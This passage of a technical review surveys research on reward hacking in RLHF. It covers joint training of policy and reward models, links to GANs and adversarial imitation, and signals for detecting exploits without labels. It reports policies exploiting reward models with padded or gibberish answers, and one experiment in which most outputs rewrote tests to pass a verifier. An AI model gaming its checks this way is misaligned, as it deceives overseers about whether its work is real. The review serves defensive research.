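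The repair did not require anyone to identify the exploit, but it is incomplete. The reward model still scores the exploit above the plain answer, because no training pair compares the two. Gold agreement measures this kind of ranking, between two policy samples. Training would still push a policy that cannot write the reference answer toward the exploit.

### Using a rule to choose the examples

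Hong, Yan and colleagues (2025), in *Cooper*, update both models at every step of reinforcement learning on mathematics problems. Their reward model reads the question, a reference answer and the policy's response, and estimates whether the response is correct. It started with training on 58,700 solutions whose labels came from a rule-based checker and a language model, with disagreements removed. Each step of Cooper then has two parts:

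1. The policy writes 16 responses to each problem, the reward model scores them, and the policy updates with GRPO.
2. The reward model trains on one new pair per problem with the Bradley-Terry loss. The positive example is a randomly chosen policy response that the rule marks correct. For the negative example, an assistant language model rewrites that response so that it reaches a wrong answer. The rule checks the rewritten version, and the assistant tries again if it isn't marked wrong. If no valid pair results, the reward model skips the problem.

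The assistant was a copy of the policy's starting model, so it added no knowledge from a stronger model. The negative examples are edited versions of the current policy's outputs, not mistakes the policy made itself.

The positive labels are more reliable than the rule's check on the negatives. On a set of 1,098 mathematics responses, 96% of those the rule accepted were correct, but 28% of those it rejected were also correct, often because it could not parse their format. Fewer than 28% of Cooper's negatives should be mislabeled, since the assistant generates them to be incorrect.

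The table gives average accuracy on five mathematics benchmarks, calculated from the individual scores.

| Reward during training | Qwen 2.5 1.5B | Llama 3.2 1B |
|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 54.6% | 38.5% |
| Frozen reward model | 29.2% | 24.8% |
| Rule alone | 57.5% | 42.2% |
| Cooper | 58.0% | 42.7% |

Hong and colleagues report an average of 38.9% for the Qwen run with a frozen reward model. Their five scores give a different average, but the collapse is clear with either figure. The frozen model's rewards jumped to nearly 1.0 around step 120 as the policy's accuracy fell, while Cooper's rewards stayed near 0.5.

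The frozen reward model was 89.4% accurate on the benchmark VerifyBench, well above the rule's 79.9%, yet the policy still learned to exploit it. Cooper's updates left that accuracy almost unchanged, at about 89.7%, so the errors that ruined the frozen run must have been on responses the benchmark barely covered. This is strong evidence that updating the reward model during training can stop the policy from exploiting it. A run with the same number of updates on pairs prepared in advance would show whether the examples need to come from the current policy.

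Cooper's practical advantage over the rule alone is only half a point. It also needs more computation and works only where answers can be checked.

### Treating the newer policy's answer as better

Shi, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Mutual-Taught for Co-adapting Policy and Reward Models*, train both models without reference answers or a rule. They first train the policy with DPO on its own responses, ranked by the reward model. They then generate responses to the same prompts from the old and new policies and label the new policy's response as better. They train the reward model on these pairs, along with pairs that the old reward model labeled.

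This experiment is one of the few on joint training that tested the reward model on responses from the trained policy. The original and updated reward models each picked the best response to each of 2,000 prompts, and GPT-4 compared their picks. The updated models won more often than the original, and the second updated model did better than the first. These results are encouraging, but they measure the quality of the top pick, not agreement across ordinary pairs of responses.

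The reward model's accuracy on RewardBench rose from 84.7% to 87.0%, almost entirely because its accuracy on reasoning rose from 86.4% to 95.7%. The policy's length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval 2 reached 54.1%, compared with 47.2% for repeated DPO with a frozen reward model.

The labels are right only if the policy update was an improvement. In the three-response example, the first policy update made the exploit more common. In pairs containing the plain answer and the exploit, the exploit would come from the newer policy 82% of the time, and so be labeled the better response. The method also filters out pairs in which the old reward model scores the newer response much lower. Here that would remove the other 18%, which are the correctly labeled pairs.

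Shi and colleagues stop training once the new policy wins fewer than 60% of comparisons with the old one. But the reward model also determines the winners, so a policy that exploits the reward model's errors would pass this test. They warn that overoptimization may occur if the rounds continue without limit.

### Preparing for the least favorable reward model

Old comparisons usually leave several reward models equally plausible. A pessimistic method trains the policy against whichever plausible model makes its changes look worst:

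$$\max_{\pi}\,\min_{r \in \mathcal{R}}\; \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}[r(x,y)] - \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_{\text{base}}}[r(x,y)]$$

Here $\pi_{\text{base}}$ is a comparison policy, and $\mathcal{R}$ is a confidence set containing every reward model that explains the comparisons nearly as well as the best one. The second term is necessary because comparisons show only differences between scores.

Suppose two reward models fit the comparisons equally well and both score the plain answer 0.5, but one scores the exploit 2.0 and the other scores it −1.0. Switching to the exploit gains 1.5 under the first model and loses 1.5 under the second. Pessimistic training uses the less favorable estimate, so the policy stays with the plain answer. The same caution would keep the policy from adopting a new kind of response that is actually better.

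*Bootstrapping LLMs via Preference-Based Policy Optimization* (Jia, 2026) applies this idea in a method called PbPO. Each round, PbPO collects new comparisons between the previous policy's responses and those of an exploratory policy, which is meant to produce responses about which existing comparisons give little information. The policy and reward model then train against each other, with a penalty in place of a strict confidence set.

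PbPO avoids new human labels but still needs a stronger model, GPT-4, to label the new comparisons. The main experiments ran for 300 rounds of 32 comparisons, or 9,600 in total.

With Llama 2 7B, PbPO averaged 57.6% on five knowledge and reasoning benchmarks, compared with 49.9% for PPO that also collected new comparisons in every round. With Qwen2 7B, PbPO averaged 72.4% and PPO 67.6%. PbPO did much worse when Jia replaced the game with ordinary reward-model training followed by policy training. These benchmarks have right answers, so they are weak evidence about open-ended responses, and they don't measure the reward model's accuracy.

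Jia also proves that the average shortfall from the best policy shrinks roughly in proportion to one over the square root of the number of comparisons, so four times as many comparisons roughly halve it. The proof assumes that the labels follow the true reward and that the reward model can represent that reward exactly. The second assumption excludes reward models too limited to represent the true reward, which cause the problems in Ackermann and colleagues' account of distribution shift.

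POWER-DL, a method that Rashidinejad and Tian (2024), in *Sail into the Headwind*, introduced, needs no new comparisons. Their game also rewards the policy for keeping its responses varied. Under certain conditions, it reduces to a single objective that trains the policy directly on the old pairs:

$$\max_{\pi}\; \log \sigma\!\left(\beta\left[\frac{\log \pi(y_w)}{|y_w|} - \frac{\log \pi(y_l)}{|y_l|} + \frac{1}{|y_w|} - \frac{1}{|y_l|}\right]\right) + \eta\beta\,\frac{\log \pi(y_w)}{|y_w|}$$

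The formula omits the prompt, and $|y|$ is a response's length. The first term makes the chosen response more probable per token than the rejected one. The second raises the chosen response's own probability, so that a bad response that won a rare comparison by chance cannot easily dominate the policy's outputs. Such wins are common, since under the Bradley-Terry model the worse of two responses that differ by 1 in true reward still wins 27% of the time.

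A good response can also lose a rare comparison by chance. This opposite error needs a different remedy. The method uses dynamic labels, which gradually move towards the value that would leave the policy unchanged. The policy still learns from pairs that appear often, but rare pairs barely move it from its starting point.

With Llama 3 8B and about 7,000 pairs from the HelpSteer2 dataset, POWER-DL raised the length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval 2 to 31.5%, compared with 18.5% for DPO. Rashidinejad and Tian report larger gains when the pairs came from other models instead of the starting policy. That was true on HelpSteer2 but not on a larger dataset, where the gains over DPO were 4.5 points with other models' pairs and 4.8 with the policy's own. POWER-DL makes the policy more cautious about sparse data, but it doesn't produce a reward model adapted to the policy's current outputs.

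### What happens when the anchor weakens

| Method | Anchor | Result of weakening it |
|---|---|---|
| APO | Human comparisons and reference answers | Without human comparisons, reward-model accuracy fell from 66.7% to 56.6% |
| Cooper | Reference answers and a rule | Not tested |
| Mutual-Taught | Assumed policy improvement and the old reward model's labels | Without the old labels, the reward model got slightly worse |
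| PbPO | Comparisons labeled by GPT-4 | With no weight on the comparisons, the reward model failed to learn |
| POWER-DL | Old comparisons and the starting policy | Without dynamic labels, the win rate fell from 31.5% to 29.6% |

APO's reward model became too inaccurate to train a policy when it learned only from reference answers and policy samples. It could fit those pairs by distinguishing GPT-4's writing from that of a 7-billion-parameter model, which does not help rank two ordinary answers. The captioning experiment of Li and colleagues failed in a similar way when human captions were always treated as better.

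In PbPO, the comparisons needed some weight, but the exact amount mattered less. Weights of 0.04 and 0.1 gave similar results.

Human comparisons may not constrain how the reward model scores a new exploit at all. The reference answers in APO and the rule in Cooper can still label it correctly, because they apply to any policy output.

The anchor matters even more when one network is both the policy and the reward model. *URPO* (2025) trains a single language model to write responses and judge them, using training data that includes human preferences. Wang and colleagues cite it as evidence that self-generated rewards often fail to produce a reliable judge without outside preference data. They warn that two models adapting to each other can learn the same shortcuts.

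### Punished improvements and forgotten exploits

APO always labels the reference answer as better, even when it is worse than the policy's answer. In the three-response example, the plain answer's score fell from 0.50 to 0.25, and it would have fallen just as far if that answer had been better than the reference. This risk was small in Cheng and colleagues' experiments because the references came from GPT-4, which was far stronger than the policies, but it grows as the policy's answers approach the references in quality. Cooper largely avoids the problem because its positive examples are the policy's own correct answers.

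Training the policy away from an exploit can also remove the examples that taught the reward model to score it low. In APO, as Cheng and colleagues describe it, each new reward model starts from the same base model and learns from the latest policy's samples. Suppose the exploit in the example has dropped to 1% of responses, and a new reward model again starts by scoring it at 2.00. One update of the same size would lower that score by only about 0.01. The policy could then return to the exploit, restarting the cycle.

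Continuing to train the same reward model caused problems in APO. The policy did best in the second epoch and then failed to learn in the third. By then, the reward model's predicted probabilities were off by an average of 9.3 percentage points, compared with 3.1 for a reward model trained afresh. Cheng and colleagues did not track individual exploits, so it's unclear whether forgetting contributed.

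Keeping samples from earlier rounds, as Wolf and colleagues did with fresh gold labels, is a more promising safeguard. They also found that a better reward model may not repair a policy that is already damaged. Policies that continued from the previous round overoptimized again in the second round, and their average gold reward stayed at or below zero in the third and fourth. Restarting from the SFT model worked better, but it discarded what the policy had learned.

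A developer can also update penalties during training and leave the reward model unchanged. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties* introduces one such method, Dynalize. A language model periodically reads the policy's responses and writes penalties for bad habits that the reward model seems to favor, and a judge applies them to every new response. In clinical counseling and creative writing, the penalties allowed longer training and improved results on outside benchmarks. Without them, the habits spread to most responses and even to the policy's reasoning, which the reward model did not score. The gains also held after the researchers retrained the reward model on the habits they had found.

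## How far does the likeness to GANs and imitation learning go?

Joint training takes its structure from generative adversarial networks (GANs), in which one network produces samples and another learns to tell them from real data. The likeness is exact if every preferred response is a reference answer and every rejected one comes from the policy. The reward model then learns how typical a response is of the references, not how good it is, and its signal fades as the policy gets closer to matching them. Using human comparisons makes joint training less like a GAN, because people can prefer responses that are rare among the references.

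Replaying old samples, a technique for stabilizing GANs, also helped in two experiments with language models. There is little evidence that other GAN stabilization techniques help there.

### What each discriminator sees

Goodfellow, Pouget-Abadie and colleagues (2014), in *Generative Adversarial Networks*, trained a generator to turn random noise into samples such as images. A discriminator sees one sample at a time and estimates the probability $D$ that it is real. If $p$ is the sample's probability in the real data and $q$ its probability under the generator, the best possible discriminator gives

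$$D^* = \frac{p}{p+q}$$

An optimal discriminator $D$ gives 0.75 to a sample three times as common in the real data as in the generator's output. Training passes the discriminator's gradient back through the image to update the generator. In theory, the only solution is a generator that matches the data distribution exactly, and then $D$ is 0.5 everywhere.

*Generative Adversarial Imitation Learning* (Ho and Ermon, 2016) applied the idea to sequences of decisions. Its method, GAIL, gives the discriminator a state and an action, such as a robot's position and its next movement, taken from either an expert or the policy. The policy earns more reward for actions that look like the expert's. *Matching Multiple Experts* (2026) describes GAIL as minimizing the Jensen-Shannon divergence, a measure of the difference between the expert's behavior and the policy's, with a bonus for varied behavior.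 The survey *An Algorithmic Perspective on Imitation Learning* (2018) notes that GAIL does not recover the expert's reward function.

Justin Fu, Katie Luo and Sergey Levine addressed this in 2017 with adversarial inverse reinforcement learning (AIRL). They built the policy's own probability for the action, $\pi$, into the discriminator:

$$D = \frac{e^{f}}{e^{f} + \pi}$$

Only $f$ has to be learned. The formula already accounts for the policy, so $f$ can describe the expert alone and stay the same when the policy changes.

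| Method | What the discriminator sees | Reward for the policy | When the policy matches the expert |
|---|---|---|---|
| GAN | One real or generated sample | None, only a gradient | $D$ is 0.5 for every sample |
| GAIL | A state and an action | $-\log(1-D)$ | 0.69 for every action |
| AIRL | A state, an action, the next state and the policy's probability for the action | $f - \log \pi$ | 0 for every action, but $f$ still differs between actions |

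For a language model that writes one response, the prompt is the state and the whole response is the action.

### What the Bradley-Terry loss learns from reference pairs

Reward models usually compare two responses instead of judging one, but the result is closely related. *Persistent Negatives for Adversarial Black-Box On-Policy Distillation* (Ma, Lahrichi and colleagues, 2026) proves it for a reward model that can give any response any score.

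Let $p$ be the distribution of reference answers to a prompt and $q$ the distribution of the policy's responses. A training pair contains response $i$ as the reference and $j$ as the policy sample with probability $p_i q_j$, and the reverse with probability $p_j q_i$. Among pairs of these two responses, $i$ is therefore the preferred one in a share of

$$\frac{p_i q_j}{p_i q_j + p_j q_i}$$

The Bradley-Terry loss is lowest when the predicted preference, $\sigma(r_i - r_j)$, equals that share. Solving for the difference in scores gives

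$$r_i - r_j = \log\frac{p_i q_j}{p_j q_i} = \log\frac{p_i}{q_i} - \log\frac{p_j}{q_j}$$

Giving every response a score of $\log(p/q)$ satisfies this condition for all pairs at once. The best score is therefore

$$r^*(x,y) = \log\frac{p(y \mid x)}{q(y \mid x)} + c(x)$$

The constant $c(x)$ can take any value for each prompt. Here is an example with three possible responses:

| Response | Share of references | Share of policy samples | Best score |
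|---|---|---|---|
| A | 60% | 20% | 1.10 |
| B | 30% | 30% | 0 |
| C | 10% | 50% | −1.61 |

The formula contains no measure of quality. If C is the best answer but the reference writers rarely gave it, C still scores 2.71 below A, and training makes the policy write it less often. A response that never appears among the references has an optimal score of minus infinity, whether it is an exploit or an improvement.

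In practice there is usually one reference per prompt, so the reward model has to generalize from other prompts. Ho and Ermon point out a similar problem in imitation learning, where matching a finite set of demonstrations exactly would rule out every action the expert happened not to take. Generalizing avoids that, but the reward model can use any feature that separates references from policy outputs. In *Right in the Right Way*, Damani, Puri and colleagues (2026) found that a discriminator trained on full stories relied heavily on their length, so the length of the policy's stories swung widely during training. Training became more stable when they gave the discriminator short descriptions of each story's plot, style and tone instead.

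### When the policy matches the references

Suppose the policy trains on the best scores, with a KL penalty measured from its current version and a penalty coefficient of 1. The best new policy is then proportional to $q \times e^{\log(p/q)}$, which equals $p$, so a single perfect update would make the policy match the reference distribution. A reward model retrained at that point would give A, B and C the same score, because reference answers and policy samples would be impossible to tell apart.

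That is a success for a GAN, whose users keep the generator and usually discard the discriminator. But a reward model should stay valid after training, because developers also use it to choose among responses, compare checkpoints or train another policy. The scores in the table would be unreliable for those uses even before the policy matched the references, because they describe how the references differ from one policy.

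AIRL suggests a partial remedy. A language model's probabilities are known, so we can add $\log q$ to each score, which leaves $\log p$. This is −0.51 for A, −1.20 for B and −2.30 for C. These values don't depend on the policy, so they wouldn't change as it trains. They still measure how common a response is among the references, so C still ranks last. For whole responses, they would also tend to fall with length, because each extra token makes the response less probable.

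Adding human comparisons changes the ranking. Suppose people prefer C to A 90% of the time, and the reward model trains on these comparisons together with the reference pairs. If there are half as many human comparisons as reference pairs, the two kinds of data cancel out and A, B and C all get the same score. With equal numbers, the scores are about 0.33 for C, 0 for B and −0.25 for A. C then scores 0.58 above A, whereas training on the human comparisons alone would put it 2.20 above.

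Once the policy matches the references, A beats C in reference pairs as often as it loses to C. The reference pairs then act as tie labels, which shrink differences in score. Only the human comparisons determine the order. This fits the result in *Adversarial Preference Optimization*, where the reward model became much less accurate without human comparisons.

### Adversarial imitation in language models

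In 2024 Zixiang Chen and colleagues introduced self-play fine-tuning (SPIN), which needs no separate discriminator. In each round, the previous version of the policy writes responses, and a loss much like DPO's trains the new policy to score human-written answers above them. A response's score is the logarithm of the ratio of its probability under the new policy to its probability under the old one. By the result above, the best new policy matches the distribution of the human data, so further training can't improve the policy once it gets there. SPIN raised a 7-billion-parameter model's average score on a set of standard benchmarks from 58.1 to 63.2.

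A similar method did badly in a later test on mathematics. In *Escaping the Verifier*, Cai, Ryabinin and Provilkov (2025) ran three rounds of DPO as a baseline, ranking expert answers above the policy's own. The best round reached 36.9% accuracy, below the 42.3% of the supervised model that training started from. The expert answers did not include reasoning, which may have put the baseline at a disadvantage.

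Cai and colleagues' method, RARO, trains one language model as both policy and critic. The critic reads a question with two answers, one from an expert and one from the policy. It reasons in writing, then picks the answer it judges to be the expert's or declares a tie. In the mathematics runs, the policy received 1 point when the critic picked the policy's answer and 0.6 for a tie. The critic received 1 point for correctly picking the expert's answer and 0.55 for a tie.

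| Task and model size | Best baseline without a verifier | RARO | Reinforcement learning with a verifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Countdown arithmetic puzzles, 1.5B | 40.7% | 54.4% | 57.7% |
| DeepMath problems, 7B | 49.3% | 57.5% | 66.2% |
| Wins against human poems, 7B | 5.9% | 25.0% | – |

Imitation works well for mathematics because matching the references is nearly the same as being correct. The critic compares only final answers, and most problems have one right answer, so the policy can't consistently match the expert while getting problems wrong. Poems have no single right answer, and GPT-5 judged them.

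The trained critic also helped choose among the policy's answers. Cai and colleagues had it run a knockout tournament among 16 answers to each question, which raised accuracy on DeepMath from 57.5% to 68.4%. Choosing at random would have left accuracy unchanged, so the critic must have ranked many of the policy's own samples correctly, which is indirect evidence of gold agreement. On poems, though, the tournament left the 7-billion-parameter model's win rate at 25.0%. The policy was still far from matching the experts on either task, so neither result shows what happens to a critic at equilibrium.

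*Black-Box On-Policy Distillation of Large Language Models* (Chi, Wu and colleagues, 2025) tests whether the discriminator has to keep learning. In its method, GAD, the discriminator is a reward model trained with the Bradley-Terry loss to score GPT-5's answers above those of a smaller student model. With the reward model frozen, the student began to exploit it after about 300 steps and wrote answers of up to 1,300 tokens. With continued updates, training stayed stable for thousands of steps.

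GAD raised the 7-billion-parameter student's score on chat prompts from 48.7 to 50.8, compared with 49.2 for fine-tuning on GPT-5's answers. A score of 50 means parity with the judge's reference answers. Even with the updated reward model, the student's answers were longer than its teacher's, averaging 414 tokens to GPT-5's 329, so part of the gain could come from the judge scoring longer answers higher. Chi and colleagues also chose checkpoints by the judge's score and by response length, which somewhat favors GAD's reported results.

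VARL, a method from Damani and colleagues, combines imitation with a separate check on quality. The policy's reward is the discriminator's probability if the response passes a verifier, and zero if it fails. On bug fixing, VARL raised accuracy from 50% to 65% while keeping the edits about as small as human ones. The discriminator alone kept the edits small but did not improve accuracy, as expected from the formula.

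In another experiment, the policy could pass the verifier by rewriting the tests instead of solving the problem. More than 96% of its outputs did so under ordinary reinforcement learning, even with a KL penalty, compared with 1% under VARL. True accuracy under VARL rose from 20% to 60%. Matching the demonstrations can't fully explain this result, because 10% of the demonstrations also rewrote the tests. A perfect discriminator would start to score such outputs higher again once their share fell below 10%. The real discriminator may have learned to classify all of them as machine-written, or the policy may have stopped producing enough of them to relearn the trick.

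### Why training can cycle

According to Goodfellow's *NIPS 2016 Tutorial* (2017), the guarantee that a GAN reaches equilibrium assumes that training can change each model's behavior directly. In practice, training changes the network parameters instead, which can cause the two models to keep adjusting to each other without settling.

Even perfect updates can do this if they are too large. In the three-response example, a KL coefficient of 0.5 instead of 1 makes the best new policy proportional to $q \times (p/q)^2$. This policy overshoots the references, giving A 85% of the time, B 14% and C 1%. A reward model retrained on these samples scores C highest, at 2.36, because C is now rarer than in the references. The next update returns the policy exactly to its original 20%, 30% and 50%, and the cycle repeats forever.

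Replaying old samples prevents the policy from returning to C. If half of the rejected responses come from the original policy, the retrained reward model scores C at −0.93, still the lowest of the three. This helps if C is an exploit, but if C is a good answer, replay prolongs the mistake of penalizing it.

### Which stabilizing techniques carry over

The evidence is strongest for replay. In 2017, Ashish Shrivastava and colleagues used a history of generated images to stabilize adversarial training. RARO stores all past answers and draws half of the critic's examples from them. In an ablation with a 1.5-billion-parameter model, DeepMath accuracy was 41.3% with replay and 35.4% without it. Without replay, the critic's reward began to fluctuate severely after about 300 steps, and the critic eventually rated everything a tie.

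Ma and colleagues added replay to GAD and kept the amount of reward-model training the same. Half of each batch came from roughly the last 16 steps. Averaged over four sets of prompts, scores rose by 1.0 to 2.0 points, depending on the student and judge, and they rose in all 24 comparisons. In one run, the reward model's accuracy on fresh samples fell below chance once with replay and six times without it. The accuracy averaged 89% even without replay, so the reward model could still easily tell the student from its teacher, and the signal was far from vanishing. Replaying samples from the last 16 steps also can't protect against exploits that return after hundreds of steps. Neither Ma and colleagues nor Cai and colleagues combined replay with human comparisons, so its value for an ordinary reward model is still uncertain.

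A gradient penalty limits how sharply a network's output can change between similar inputs. Ishaan Gulrajani and colleagues proposed it in 2017 for a type of GAN that measures Wasserstein distance. *Aligning LLMs with Domain Invariant Reward Models* applies it in an LLM reward model, but only to the critic that measures the distance between old and new texts. The part that scores responses has no penalty, so the experiment doesn't show whether adding one there would make exploits harder to find.

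Slow target copies come from reinforcement learning, where Timothy Lillicrap and colleagues used them for continuous control in 2015. Beigi and colleagues copy a classifier that takes a frozen reward model's internal representations as input. The policy trains against the copy, which moves 0.5% of the way towards the latest classifier at each update, so the copy's old parameters still have half their weight after about 138 updates.

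Update ratios control how often each model learns. Goodfellow and colleagues' original algorithm allowed several discriminator updates for each generator update, although their experiments used one. Tests with language models have mostly varied the balance in other ways:

- Size: Chi and colleagues found that replacing a 3-billion-parameter discriminator with a 7-billion one lowered a 3-billion student's score from 48.9 to 47.8.
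- Head start: The 7-billion student's score fell from 50.8 to 49.0 when the discriminator skipped its initial training alongside the student.
- Loss weights: Cai and colleagues gave the policy 80%, 67% or 33% of the combined training loss on poems, and validation scores were 64.0, 68.8 and 66.2.

These results favor models of similar strength, but they don't give a ratio that a developer could reuse. Ackermann and colleagues ran a closer test in ordinary RLHF and got better policies when they retrained the reward model less often.

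Pairwise comparison itself stabilizes training. In GAD, replacing the Bradley-Terry loss with a loss that classifies each answer separately lowered the 3-billion-parameter student's score from 48.9 to 47.9. RARO's accuracy on DeepMath fell from 41.3% to 36.9% when the critic judged answers one at a time, and to 38.6% when it compared them without a tie option. Ties don't restore the missing signal at equilibrium, because if all answers to a question tie, they earn the same reward and the policy stops changing. This is still safer than learning from random verdicts.

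Even with these techniques, RARO's rewards oscillated on poems, and Damani and colleagues report that they reduced instability in VARL without eliminating it.

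## Which signals reveal an exploit without a label?

Joint training lowers the reward model's scores for the policy's outputs in general. A developer who could tell which outputs were exploits could withhold reward from those alone. Without labels, the evidence has to come from the models. Reward models may give the same response different scores, or the response may cause unusual activity inside the reward model or the policy.

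Signals that need no label catch many crude exploits, and policies trained with them are usually better. They are weak against responses that every reward model overrates, and when exploits are rare, even an accurate detector gives mostly false alarms. The largest reduction in exploits comes from Adversarial Reward Auditing (ARA), which lowered the rate of cheating on programming tests from 56.9% to 18.4%, though it also relied on task metrics.

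### Disagreement between reward models

Reward models trained on the same comparisons with different random seeds tend to agree on familiar responses and differ on strange ones. A group of them, known as an ensemble, can supply a single reward in several ways. A developer can take the average score, take the lowest score, or subtract a penalty for disagreement:

$$r_{\text{pen}}(x,y) = \operatorname{mean}_k\, r_k(x,y) - \lambda \operatorname{Var}_k\, r_k(x,y)$$

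Here is an invented example with three reward models and λ at 1:

| Response | Three scores | Average | Lowest | Average minus variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary answer | 1.2, 1.0, 1.1 | 1.1 | 1.0 | 1.09 |
| Gibberish | 2.4, −0.5, 0.2 | 0.7 | −0.5 | −0.83 |
| Padded answer | 2.0, 1.9, 2.1 | 2.0 | 1.9 | 1.99 |

The first reward model alone would rank the gibberish highest. Any of the three ensemble rewards corrects that error, but none corrects the score for padding, because all three models make the same mistake.

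In *Helping or Herding?* (2023), Jacob Eisenstein and colleagues found that reward model ensembles reduced exploitation but did not eliminate it, because their members had similar errors. Ensembles whose members came from separate pretraining runs generalized better than those whose members differed only in fine-tuning, but even the separately pretrained members shared some errors.

Disagreement is also a weak indicator of quality for ordinary responses. Bukharin and colleagues trained two reward models on labels from a gold model and compared an uncertainty signal with the gold reward. The correlation was −0.05 on SFT samples and −0.70 on samples from Adv-RM's attacker. They conclude that large disagreement indicates a bad response but small disagreement is mostly noise, so penalizing disagreement directly may add noise to policy training.

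In their notation, however, the signal is $r_1 - \lambda r_2$ rather than the difference between the two scores. If λ was about 10, as in their attacks, the signal is almost entirely the second model's score with its sign reversed. The −0.70 would then mean mainly that the second model gave the attacks low scores. The −0.05 would mean that it could hardly rank ordinary responses, which would be surprising for a trained reward model. A smaller λ in this test would explain the figures better.

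Later results also give little reason to prefer a disagreement penalty to a plain average. In *Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF*, Miao, Ding and colleagues (2025) trained policies with all three kinds of ensemble reward and had GPT-4 compare them with policies trained on InfoRM, their own reward model. With Mistral 7B on helpfulness prompts, InfoRM won 40% and lost 20% of comparisons against the average, won 50% and lost 20% against the disagreement penalty, and won 56% and lost 16% against the lowest score. The average was therefore the strongest of the three with Mistral 7B, although the lowest score was strongest with Llama 2 7B.

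*Uncertainty-Aware Reward Discounting for Mitigating Reward Hacking* (Singha, 2026) discounts rewards when value estimates or simulated annotators disagree. The method reduced exploits by up to 93.6% in simple grid worlds and control tasks, not language models. It assumes that the amount of disagreement bounds the reward's error, which fails when the estimates or annotators share the same error.

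### Outliers in a compressed representation

A single reward model can also supply a warning if its internal representation keeps mainly what matters for preferences. Miao, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *InfoRM*, trained such a model with an information bottleneck:

$$\max\; I(S;Y) - \beta\, I(X;S \mid Y)$$

Here $X$ is the text, $Y$ the human choice and $S$ the representation. The first term rewards information that predicts the choice, and the second penalizes the rest. As in RLP-UML, the network represents each response as a normal distribution. It then scores a random point drawn from that distribution. Training minimizes the Bradley-Terry loss plus β times the KL divergence from a standard normal distribution, so dimensions that don't help predict preferences turn into noise. Information about length can survive the compression if annotators favored longer responses, because it helps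 predict their choices.

In a simulation with a gold reward model and a quarter of the labels flipped, the gold reward fell late in training with an ordinary reward model but kept rising with InfoRM. For policies trained on real human preferences, most of the responses that GPT-4 identified as overoptimized lay far from the SFT model's responses in InfoRM's representation.

The Cluster Separation Index (CSI) measures how far a whole set of responses has moved. It groups the policy's responses into clusters and finds the distance $d_i$ from each cluster's center to the nearest SFT response:

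$$\text{CSI} = \sum_i |C_i|\, d_i$$

If 100 responses all lie in clusters at a distance of 0.2 from an SFT response, the CSI is 20. If ten of them move to a cluster at a distance of 5, the CSI rises to 68. In a run against an ordinary reward model, the CSI jumped between steps 600 and 700, when the outliers appeared. Miao and colleagues note that the warning is somewhat delayed and requires running the models on test prompts.

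The 2025 version of InfoRM tests each response separately, using the Mahalanobis distance from the SFT responses:

$$D_M(s) = \sqrt{(s-\mu)^\top \Sigma^{-1} (s-\mu)}$$

The mean $\mu$ and covariance matrix $\Sigma$ describe the SFT responses. Suppose the representation has two uncorrelated dimensions with standard deviations of 1 and 0.1. A response 2 units from the mean along the wide dimension has a Mahalanobis distance of 2, but one 0.5 units away along the narrow dimension has a distance of 5. If the SFT responses follow a normal distribution, the squared distance follows a chi-squared distribution, so an SFT response has a 14% chance of a distance of at least 2 and a 0.0004% chance of a distance of at least 5. The Mahalanobis Outlier Probability (MOP) is the share of policy responses for which this chance is below 1%.

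Across four language models and 15 datasets, responses that GPT-4 labeled as exploits had much larger distances than the policy's other responses. Euclidean distance did not clearly separate exploits from other responses, and outliers in a standard reward model were not a reliable sign of exploitation. MOP stayed low early in training and then rose sharply.

GPT-4's instructions covered known habits such as excessive caution, irrelevant answers and repetition, so these tests could miss an unfamiliar exploit. A policy that learned a better kind of answer could also move far from the SFT model and be flagged as an exploit. Miao and colleagues remove outlying SFT responses to make the distribution closer to normal, so the test may flag more than 1% of ordinary responses.

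### Energy loss in the policy

Miao, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *The Energy Loss Phenomenon in RLHF*, look inside the policy instead of the reward model. They define the energy of a hidden state as the sum of the absolute values of its numbers. The energy loss of layer $\ell$ is

$$\Delta E_\ell = \|h_\ell^{\text{in}}\|_1 - \|h_\ell^{\text{out}}\|_1$$

If the layer receives (3, −2, 1) and outputs (1, −1, 2), the energy drops from 6 to 4, a loss of 2. The loss for a full response is the average over all its tokens.

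Energy loss in the final layer rose during PPO on every model tested. It rose most for responses that GPT-4 labeled as exploits, using a procedure like the one for InfoRM. One possible reason comes from a theorem that, under certain conditions, greater energy loss lowers an upper limit on the information that the prompt and response share. The shared information itself may not fall, since it could already be below the new limit. The theorem also covers only relevance to the prompt, and an answer padded with relevant detail can still be an exploit.

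Their method, EPPO, subtracts a penalty from the reward:

$$\hat r = r - \eta\,\big|\Delta E^{\text{SFT}} - \Delta E^{\text{policy}}\big|$$

With Llama 3 8B on AlpacaFarm, GPT-4 preferred EPPO's responses to ordinary PPO's in 68% of comparisons and preferred PPO's in 12%. Against InfoRM, EPPO won 39% and lost 25%. These results show that the penalty improves policies, but they don't measure how often the signal is correct for an individual response. The penalty applies to every change in energy loss, including the smaller increases in normal responses.

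### Splitting a learned reward into features

A detector would be more useful if it showed why a response scored too high. Beigi, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *IR³*, start with a finished policy and the model it came from, and reconstruct the reward that would explain the difference:

1. For each prompt, take one response from the trained policy and four from its starting model.
2. Train a new scoring network to pick out the trained policy's response.
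3. Break the network's final representation into sparse features, of which only a few are active for any response.
4. Find the features that contribute unusually large amounts to the scores of known exploits.

The ideal score in step 2 uses the same formula as for reference pairs, with the trained policy's outputs as the references and the starting model's outputs as the policy samples. The score therefore reflects what training encouraged, good or bad.

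Because the last layer is linear, the score splits into a sum:

$$\hat R(x,y) = \sum_i \omega_i f_i(x,y) + c$$

Here $f_i$ is a feature's activity and $\omega_i$ its fixed weight. A feature's hacking index compares its average contribution on known exploits, $\bar H_i$, with its mean $\mu_i$ and standard deviation $\sigma_i$ on general data:

$$H_i = \frac{\bar H_i - \mu_i}{\sigma_i}$$

Suppose a feature for repeated points adds 0.3 to the score on general data, with a standard deviation of 0.2, but adds 0.9 on exploits. Its index is (0.9 − 0.3) / 0.2 = 3. A helpfulness feature that adds 1.4 on general data, with a standard deviation of 0.5, and 1.5 on exploits has an index of 0.2. IR³ marks features with an index above 2 and a positive contribution, and uses the sum of their contributions as the exploit signal.

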